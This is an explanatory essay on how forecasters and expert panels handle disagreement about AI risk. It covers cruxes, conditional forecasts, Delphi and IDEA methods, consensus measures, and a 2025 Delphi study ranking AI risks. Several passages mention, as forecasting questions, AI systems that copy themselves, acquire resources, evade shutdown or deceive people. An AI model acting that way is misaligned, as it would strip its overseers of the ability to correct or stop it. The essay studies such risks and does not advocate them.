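# Finding the Questions Worth Resolving in Disagreement About AI Risk

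## What a crux is and when it is worth resolving

Researchers and forecasters disagree widely about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to destroy humanity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A smaller study the next year recruited people with more extreme views on each side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's eleven "concerned" participants ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while its eleven "skeptics" ended at 0.12%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%.

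Nobody can check such estimates for decades, so organizers of expert panels and structured debates look for related questions that will resolve (forecasters' term for getting a definite answer) within a few years. Such a question is a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate for the long-term question.

Superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptics, are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts over short periods. The label "superforecaster" alone is a poor reason to prefer their 0.38% to the domain experts' 3%. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of two years or less, and nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to forecasts eight decades out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with the tournament's domain experts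 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate.

The ultimate question is the larger matter in dispute. In the 2023 study it was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. How far apart people seem depends heavily on which ultimate question they are asked. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% for the concerned and 1% for the skeptics. When they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halved population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from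 AI* uses a different threshold, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

A conditional forecast connects a crux to the ultimate question. It is the probability someone gives for the ultimate question assuming the crux has a particular answer, as in "if the answer is yes, I would put the risk at 15%." It need not express a view about causes. Governments tend to adopt strict rules after something alarms them, so someone may forecast a higher risk if the United States adopts strict AI rules and still think the rules themselves would help. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have reasoned this way, so their conditional forecasts are a bad guide to which policies they thought wise.

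### A forecast is an average of its conditional forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 25% chance that some AI system will evade a serious attempt to shut it down by 2030, and if that happened she would raise her estimate to 25%. These three numbers fix a fourth. Out of 100 futures as she imagines them, 25 contain the evasion, and a quarter of those 25, or 6.25, end in catastrophe. Her overall figure requires 10 catastrophes. The remaining 3.75 must fall among the 75 futures without an evasion, which makes her risk 5% if the answer is no:

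10% = (25% × 25%) + (75% × 5%)

A person's forecast on the ultimate question equals the average of their two conditional forecasts, one for each answer to the crux, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If C is a yes on the crux and U is a yes on the ultimate question, then P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C). Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for only one of the conditional forecasts, P(U given C), and used this rule to calculate the other.

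The rule implies that a forecaster can expect her forecast to change, but should not expect it to rise on average. A yes would move this forecaster up by 15 points and a no would move her down by only 5, but she thinks a no is three times as likely, so the rise and the fall, weighted by their chances, cancel exactly. She can still expect to move by 7.5 points on average, in one direction or the other. Anyone who expects to become more worried, on balance, ought to be more worried now. One skeptic in the study worked this out on a call. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," they wrote, and proposed to multiply it by ten.

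A low estimate also limits how far a person can expect it to rise. Someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Skeptics will therefore expect small changes, in percentage points, from almost any question. This is one reason the researchers scored changes on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than going from 15% to 18%.

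People do break the rule. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1%, the chance that a crux resolves yes at 10%, and the risk if it does at 50% has contradicted themselves, because the yes branch alone contributes 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts for such errors and asked participants to revise the faulty ones. The researchers dropped six sets that stayed incoherent, along with seven that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux resolved no. That error rate is low, but coherent forecasts can still be poor.

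### Three ways for an answer to matter

The answer to a question can be useful because it would change one person's estimate of the risk. Someone worried about AI might become much less worried on learning that leading alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had halved their own estimates. An answer can also narrow the gap between two people. Both might be alarmed by an AI that copies itself and evades shutdown, and disagree only about whether one will appear. Or an answer can change what a decision-maker does. A company that would hold back any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs to know whether its new model can do so.

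It can be hard to judge by intuition how much resolving a question would narrow the gap between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary case in which one question closes it almost completely. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI brought about explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once 2030 arrives, they will nearly agree about the risk, whether or not the growth has happened.

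The study's real participants were asked something similar, and it went differently.

The question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Two members of the concerned group, whom the researchers call Stella and Vincent, gave this a 52% and a 35% chance. If it happened, Stella would put the risk at 1%, reasoning that growth on that scale, under human control, would show that people had learned to manage very capable systems. Vincent would put it at 60%, reasoning that economically useful AI and world-ending AI have much in common. If it didn't happen, Stella would say 19.8% and Vincent 13.9%. These numbers imply overall estimates of about 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. Such growth would widen the gap to 59 points, and its absence would narrow the gap to 6. Using the average of their two probabilities for the growth, the expected gap is about 29 points.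 The question is probably worth asking because the answer would change both their estimates a great deal, but it is a bad way to bring them together. Across both groups, ten participants took such growth as a sign of higher risk, eight as a sign of lower risk, and four as no sign at all.

Trust in particular researchers can have the same effect. The median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and would rise to about 32% otherwise. The median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.1% either way. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to lower their estimates that much, so the concerned participants will probably become more worried.

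An answer may change people's views and bring them closer together without changing any practical choice. One skeptic held that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. Even evidence that moved this person's estimate from one figure to the other would not change the policy response they favored.

A test can affect a decision if one of its possible results would move an estimate across the threshold for acting, however small the change. A regulator might demand extra safeguards for any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. If a model's estimated risk is 4%, a test that will leave the estimate at either 3% or 6% is worth running, even though it can change the estimate by at most two percentage points. If the estimate is 40%, a test that will leave it at 20% or 60% makes no difference to the decision,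 because the regulator will demand the safeguards either way.

### Red flags

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a crux only if it ranks high when they count both how much an event would change someone's mind and how likely the event is. People arguing about AI often use the word more loosely, for any event that would change their minds dramatically. The researchers call an event a red flag if it would sharply raise someone's estimate of the risk, and a green flag if it would sharply lower it, however improbable that person thinks the event is. One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of disasters in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, then within three years causes a second disaster ten times as large. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened by 2030, but gave it only about a 0.2% chance.

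Another question was whether METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the study, explained why the question still had little information value for the skeptics in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). They thought a yes so unlikely that they did not expect to learn much by 2030. The weighted-average rule supports this explanation. If a forecaster starts at 0.1%, gives a yes a 1% chance and would move to 1% after a yes, then a no should lower the forecast only to about 0.09%.

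Whether something is a red flag or a strong crux therefore depends on whose probabilities are used. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much the skeptics would learn from each question if the concerned group's probabilities were correct, the METR question rose from eighth place to second, and its score increased more than a hundredfold. A ranking by expected change depends on the forecaster's own view of what is likely, which may be what is in dispute. This is a good reason to list red flags separately, with the estimate each person would hold if they occurred. If one does occur, the people it surprises will already have recorded what they would conclude.

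### Disagreements that no forecast can settle

Some people would still disagree about AI even if they agreed completely about what will happen. In the 2023 study, participants gave the year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. This is a factual disagreement that events will eventually settle. But some participants added that they did not necessarily regard such a displacement as bad. Two people could both answer 2045, and one could dread it while the other accepted it calmly. No crux would resolve their disagreement, because they differ over what is worth preserving.

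Similarly, people who agree on a forecast can still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. One skeptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone else might accept the same 1% for faster medical progress, and a third person might object that no company has the right to accept it on everyone's behalf.

Assigning blame raises the same difficulty. Under the study's rules, a terrorist attack counts as an AI-caused disaster if AI gave the attacker a much more dangerous bioweapon than they could otherwise have had. Forecasters can estimate the chance of such an attack, and a panel can decide afterwards whether one qualified, but this doesn't determine how much of the blame belongs to the terrorist, the company that released the model, or the government that allowed the release.

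Disagreements about evidence are harder to classify. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study describes the concerned group as more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and the skeptics as doubtful that such arguments help in forecasting. These attitudes are neither predictions about AI nor moral positions. A long enough run of resolved questions might show which attitude leads to better forecasts, but resolving a single crux will not.

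Most policy disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether governments should pause the training of larger models depends partly on factual questions, such as whether rivals abroad would continue and whether safety researchers would make use of the time. It also depends on how long a delay in AI's benefits people should tolerate and who is entitled to impose it. Only the factual questions can become cruxes, so the first step is to separate them from the rest.

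## How Delphi panels work and what their convergence shows

Once someone has separated the factual questions in a dispute from the rest, they can put those questions to a panel of experts. The Delphi method is a long-established way of doing this when the experts disagree. Panelists answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and before each new round they see a summary of the others' answers. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommended the method to companies trying to build AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and a 2026 Delphi study asked 272 experts about AI risk. Panelists' answers usually draw closer together from round to round, which is sometimes, but not always, a sign that the panel is getting closer to the truth.

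Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest therefore fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody ever found out whether the true number lay in the final range.

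### A Delphi study, round by round

The organizers first choose panelists for their knowledge rather than at random, so 80% agreement on a panel doesn't mean that 80% of the field agrees. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021. The median panel had 31 members in the first round. In 29% of the studies, organizers recruited by asking participants to suggest others, which risks filling a panel with colleagues who think alike.

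In an open first round, panelists describe in their own words what they think matters, and the organizers turn the replies into a list of statements or questions. Only 22% of the health studies began this way. Two-thirds began with a fixed list and left space for comments, so the organizers had already decided most of what the panel would consider.

Each panelist then answers privately, either by rating a statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or by giving a number such as a date or a probability. They may also add their reasons. The organizers keep the answers anonymous so that no one dominates the group, as tends to happen in committees. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) cites research showing that the person who talks most has a large influence on a group's opinion, and that influence over the group does not correlate significantly with competence.

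Next, the organizers report the answers back to the panel. In RAND's version, they gave everyone the median and the interquartile range, the range covering the middle half of the answers. They asked people whose answers fell well away from the median to justify them, circulated a summary of the justifications, and then collected and circulated counterarguments. Many later studies are less careful with the reasons. Almost all the health studies reported some summary of the group's answers, but 62% did not say how the organizers had analyzed the written comments. This is a serious gap, because a panelist who sees only the median is given no reason to move toward it.

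Panelists then answer again, and the cycle repeats until the organizers stop it. Among the health studies, 30% stopped after a preset number of rounds, 23% when enough panelists agreed, and 9% when the answers no longer changed much, while 46% did not make their reason clear. Stopping as soon as agreement crosses a threshold is a flawed rule, because agreement might have fallen back below the threshold in another round.

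### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that lets the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. Researchers had already used the protocol in environmental risk assessment and political science.

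Each expert first looks into the question alone and makes a private estimate. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates, without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. They share evidence, question each other's reasoning, and may discover that they understood the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula, usually a simple average. Nobody asks the experts to agree. An expert who isn't persuaded by the discussion can keep their first estimate, and it will count as much as anyone else's.

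When the experts are estimating a quantity, the facilitator asks each of them four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it, so the protocol has them think about the extremes first. The confidence question lets the facilitator convert everyone's intervals to the same confidence level and compare them. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 10, a highest value of 50 and a best guess of 20, and is 60% confident in the interval. To get a 90% interval, the facilitator multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit moves from 10 to 15 below the best guess and the upper limit from 30 to 45 above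 it, so the new interval runs from 5 to 65. This conversion is rough because real uncertainty may not stretch in proportion. If the experts are estimating a probability, the facilitator normally drops the confidence question because they would have to give a probability about a probability.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They asked 76 participants in eight groups to estimate 14 future quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, then scored the estimates once the true values were known. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, a gain that comes from averaging and needs no discussion. The second round improved both pooled and individual estimates.

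### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of a panel that gives the same answer, or one of a few neighboring answers. Under a typical rule, a panel reaches consensus on a statement if at least 75% of members choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 81% of the studies used some form of percent agreement, with thresholds from 40% to 100%.

Researchers can find consensus more easily if they haven't defined it beforehand. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Researchers claimed to assess consensus in 98 of them but defined it in only 72. They concluded that their panels had reached consensus in 86 studies, but had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Reporting may not have improved much since. In the more recent health studies, 36% of the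 research teams reported choosing their definition beforehand, and 61% did not say when they chose it.

The rating scale matters too. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues, who compared three scales using the same 75% threshold. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most, but the researchers also counted different numbers of points on each scale as agreement. A reader who sees only "consensus at 75%" cannot detect such a difference.

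The interquartile range suits numerical answers better, but it can still hide a minority. If sixteen panelists put a risk at 10% and four put it at 90%, the interquartile range is zero. The range can also make a panel look more united than it is about small probabilities. If the middle half of estimates runs from 0.1% to 5%, the range is less than five percentage points, but the highest of those estimates is 50 times the lowest.

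Stability is how little the answers change between rounds. A panel can be stable without agreeing. In a few early Delphi studies, opinion gathered around two separate values, as if the panel contained two schools of thought. Counting the panelists who changed their answers would be more informative here than tracking the median, which can stay the same while answers on both sides of it change.

All these measures depend partly on how readily the panelists conform. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round Delphi 1,000 times, varying how far the experts moved toward the group's opinion. They scored each measure's dependence on this tendency from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Seven of the nine measures scored between 0.2 and 0.504. The interquartile range scored only 0.083, but it depended more than any other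 measure on the number of panelists. Two panels with identical evidence could therefore report different levels of consensus because one was larger or its members conformed more readily.

A panel can do well on all three measures while moving away from the truth. Suppose seven engineers estimate how many months a tunnel will take to dig, and it ends up taking 40. After the first round, the organizers circulate a comment that a similar tunnel took 20 months. None of the engineers knows that the ground there was unusually easy to dig.

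| | Round 1 (months) | Round 2 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 10 | 15 |
| Engineer B | 15 | 18 |
| Engineer C | 20 | 20 |
| Engineer D | 25 | 20 |
| Engineer E | 35 | 22 |
| Engineer F | 40 | 25 |
| Engineer G | 60 | 30 |
| Median | 25 | 20 |
| Interquartile range | 15 to 40 | 18 to 25 |
| Within 5 months of the median | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The interquartile range has shrunk from 25 months to 7, and agreement has risen from 29% to 86%. If nobody changes their answer in a third round, the result will be stable as well. But the median has gone from 15 months too low to 20 months too low, and Engineer F has abandoned the correct answer.

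### Accuracy against ordinary groups

A panel's median estimate improves more often than it gets worse, at least on questions researchers can check. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported a series of experiments that RAND ran with students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions had answers in an almanac, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students gave an estimate, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80, so it improved in 64% of the cases where it moved. Dalkey thought this showed that the method was useful but called the size of the improvement "not particularly impressive".

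Face-to-face discussion seems to produce less accurate answers than anonymous questionnaires. In one of the experiments, small groups of graduate students answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and discussed others until they reached a consensus. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on 7, a difference that chance could explain. Dalkey also described a study by Robert Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups did better on 13 indices, and worse on 2, than groups that used whatever methods they liked. Campbell then brought the two Delphi groups together to discuss some of the indices in person, and their forecasts got worse in seven cases out of nine.

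*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the later experiments. Twelve studies found Delphi more accurate than averaging the answers of people who had no contact with each other, two found it less accurate, and two found no difference. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and no different in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured methods. This is a good record, but the counts don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original method, for example in how much the panelists know and what kind of feedback they get. They thought a panel of specialists exchanging reasons might do better than students exchanging medians, but few studies had tested this.

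Almanac questions are also an odd substitute for forecasts. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) addressed this by giving eight groups of about 20 students and graduates 40 questions about the near future. They obtained satisfactory answers for 32, and on these Delphi was generally at least as effective as it had been on almanac questions. But as with the superforecasters' record, success over short periods only weakly supports forecasts about 2100.

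In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman, who was also at RAND, judged the conventional method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal exercise. Rowe and Wright's tally makes this judgment seem too harsh on accuracy alone. Sackman's complaints about loose procedure hold up better, since many researchers still don't report what they counted as consensus or why they stopped.

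### Who changes their answer, and why

The RAND experiments also produced detailed records of who changed their answers. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely they were to change it, up to a point, and the larger the change. Dalkey described two forces acting on each person, and found the "pull of the median" much stronger than the effect of distance from the truth.

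The groups improved partly because the students who kept their answers had tended to be more accurate to begin with than those who changed them. When the less accurate students moved toward the group's average, the average shifted toward the answers of those who had not moved, and so toward the truth. Dalkey found that this did not explain all of the improvement, and suggested that seeing the feedback had also brought out knowledge that had not come out in the first round.

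This mechanism works only if the outliers are wrong. Students who are badly mistaken about the number of telephones in Africa will often give answers far from everyone else's, and they are right to reconsider. But when most specialists share a mistake, the outliers may be the only ones who have avoided it, and the same tendency to reconsider will then move the best-informed people toward the error. Panelists can't tell from the feedback which situation they are in.

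People also converge without any feedback. In an experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people answered twenty almanac questions, saw a summary, and answered again. A separate group of 11 answered the same questions twice with no summary and no reminder of their first answers. On all but two questions the second group converged about as much as the first, and its answers were as accurate. Much of the convergence must have come from people thinking again. The summary did affect where the answers ended up. The new interquartile range fell inside the old one on every question when people saw the summary, but on only 13 of the 20 when they didn't.

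Dalkey listed three causes of convergence, which were social pressure, rethinking, and information passing between panelists, but could not determine how much each contributed. If panelists converged mainly because they exchanged information, sharing reasons should make their answers more accurate. Dalkey tested this by having one group explain any answer outside the interquartile range and circulating the explanations, while a control group saw only medians and quartiles. Circulating the reasons did not increase accuracy. In an earlier experiment that included reasons, the answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. These results don't show that reasons never help, because the students may have had little to teach each other about topics like telephones in Africa. Delphi should work better for experts from different fields, since they know different things.

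More recent experiments, which Schifano and Niederberger summarize, have looked at how the presentation of feedback affects people:

- Barrios and colleagues found that participants were more likely to move toward the group's opinion if the feedback put agreement above 75%. Below that level, some seemed to vote deliberately against the majority, possibly to influence the result.
- Meijering and Tobi randomly varied whether experts saw their own previous answers. Those who did were less likely to change them, though the final level of consensus was no different.
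- Brookes and colleagues found that patients and health professionals agreed more after seeing results broken down by group. MacLennan and colleagues ran a similar randomized comparison and could not confirm this.

The result from Barrios and colleagues complicates the common use of 75% agreement as the threshold for consensus in Delphi studies. If a panel starts just above that threshold, telling its members so may raise agreement further.

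### Does agreement mean accuracy?

There is a reasonable case for trusting experts who agree. If several people work separately on a question and reach similar answers, the simplest explanation is often that they followed the evidence. The RAND data partly support this. In the first round, before anyone had seen the group's opinion, the average error rose steadily with the spread of the answers. But the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26, so the spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question.

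Spread became a less dependable guide to error after feedback. For the same spread, second-round answers had larger errors than first-round answers, because feedback had reduced disagreement more than it had reduced error. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". A narrow range in the first round is thus better evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow range in the third. Anyone judging a Delphi result needs the first-round distribution as well as the final median.

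Even people who never see each other's answers can make the same mistake for the same reason. They may have read the same papers, trained under the same people, or reasoned from the same famous example. A simple model shows how much this matters. If each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of their average error is:

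σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 25 experts' errors are uncorrelated, the typical error of their average is one-fifth of a single expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 72% of a single expert's, slightly worse than the average of two independent experts. Adding a thousand more experts of the same kind would hardly help. Dalkey found signs of shared error even among the students, whose first-round medians were further from the truth than they would have been if the answers had scattered randomly around it.

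Dropout can also create agreement. Suppose 13 members of a 20-person panel (65%) support a statement. If four of the seven dissenters stop replying, support rises to 13 out of 16, or 81%, and the statement passes a 75% threshold without anyone changing their mind. Losses on this scale are common. Among the health studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer participants than the first. Gargon and colleagues, quoted by Schifano and Niederberger, suspect that people with minority opinions are the ones who leave, though researchers seldom record why participants drop out.

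Organizers can reduce dropout by inviting every panelist to every round. Many invite only those who answered the previous round, so anyone who misses one questionnaire is permanently excluded. Boel and colleagues found a response rate of 61% when organizers invited everyone to every round, against 46% when they invited only the previous round's respondents. Organizers could also report how the people who left had voted and recalculate the final result with their last answers included.

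Conformity and learning are harder to tell apart, since both bring people closer together. The panelists' written reasons are the best way to distinguish them. A panelist who halves an estimate might cite a measurement they hadn't known about, which others can check, or write only that the group seemed lower, in which case neither the change nor the resulting agreement adds any evidence. A control group that answers twice without feedback would also help, because it shows how much people would have converged anyway.

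### Delphi as a map of disagreement

Defenders of Delphi can reply that these criticisms apply to a misuse of the method. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that there was "no particular attempt to arrive at unanimity" and that a spread of opinion in the last round was the normal outcome. The organizers took a median so that nobody had to give in. On this view, convergence is a byproduct, and a study can succeed without it.

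People who think Delphi is meant to produce agreement have reasonable grounds. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, said they had devised the method to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". In RAND's current guidance, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe developing a group consensus "which is used as a form of evidence".

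But the defense clearly works for policy Delphi, a version Murray Turoff proposed in 1970. Its organizers look for the strongest opposing positions on an issue and the arguments for each. They choose panelists who are likely to disagree, then use the later rounds to find out why they disagree. A panel that ends up split has succeeded if a reader can see who is on each side and why.

Some ordinary Delphi studies have borrowed part of this approach. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study from 2026, required 85% agreement for consensus. It kept the items that still fell short after the third round and reported them as areas of divergence. In *Information and counselling on post-mortem reproduction*, also from 2026, the organizers decided in advance that consensus alone would not be enough reason to stop, because they expected to learn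 from the points on which specialists remained divided.

Organizers who map disagreement still have to guard against conformity and dropout. If dissenters leave or give in, their position disappears from the map, and readers will take the remaining views for the whole range. Organizers also have to keep the reasons specific. Recording that experts "differed on the pace of progress" doesn't help anyone find a crux. If the organizers instead record that the people at 5% expect a particular obstacle to last ten years and the people at 40% expect it to be overcome within two, someone can write a question about the obstacle and wait for the answer.

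## What Delphi panels on AI risk have agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks from AI, in which 272 AI experts took part in the autumn of 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They broadly agreed that the public is highly vulnerable to these risks and that AI developers and governments should deal with them, but disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a much smaller study published in December 2025, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would add to the damage from one type of attack.

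### Who took part and what they rated

Saeri and colleagues counted someone as an expert if they had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. They emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional contacts, and let experts sign up through a public form. They could calculate a response rate only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Nine panelists worked at companies building the most advanced AI. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are.

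The 24 risks came from an MIT catalog that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and job losses to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, about eight each on average. For each risk, they rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. An expert who rated eight risks gave 224 of these ratings, in addition to estimating how severe the harm would be. The researchers decided against dividing the risks more finely because the survey was already so demanding.

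To estimate severity, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The rounds took place in September, October and November. Experts saw charts of the group's answers, the written comments, and summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The dropout rate was similar to the average in the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed.

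### Which risks came out highest

Five risks had the highest average severity. They were dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, for example), competitive dynamics (developers or states racing to release unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Their averages ran from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order among them means very little. The chances of catastrophic harm were further apart:

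| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The experts expected mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk, but their estimates for five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No estimate fell below 5%. Most of the largest reductions were for risks that had started high. The researchers could not tell whether the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce or the estimates had more room to fall.

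Comparisons between risks are also shaky because different experts rated different risks. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, against 163 for lack of transparency. A high ranking may therefore partly reflect how worried the specialists in that field tend to be. The researchers also asked the whole panel to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote, although it ranked 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of the experts.

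### What counts as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria, such as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. If several types of harm were possible, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart of the results.

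The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and some experts added up losses over the full five years. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, enough to reach the threshold over five years. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the harm would count as catastrophic even if AI were making society better off overall. The same expert asked how to classify a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fell into a gap between the top two levels.

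The experts used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than forecasting tournaments, which have set it at about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Both sets of figures could be right, because the experts were not giving each of 18 separate threats a 10% chance of destroying civilization. Adding the 18 probabilities together would also be a mistake, because one event can fall under several risks. An AI-assisted bioweapon attack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

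The published probabilities are means, which a few high estimates can raise substantially. If eight experts say 5% and two say 90%, the mean is 22%, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, though none of the ten gave an estimate near 22%. The panel's figure has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 26%, which measures the precision of the mean, and individual estimates can be spread much more widely.

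Readers also can't tell how much of the harm AI would add. In a comment on the announcement by one of the study's co-authors, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. Fraud, inequality and propaganda would do a lot of damage without AI, and an expert might attribute most of it to AI simply because AI is now involved in so much. One panelist had a similar doubt about a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them from getting transplants. The formula looks less harmful if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover.

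### Agreement and change between rounds

The experts agreed most about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. Their median vulnerability rating for AI users and people affected by AI was 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all the risks. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies got 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. People affected by AI got only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert wrote, "Affected stakeholders lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk."

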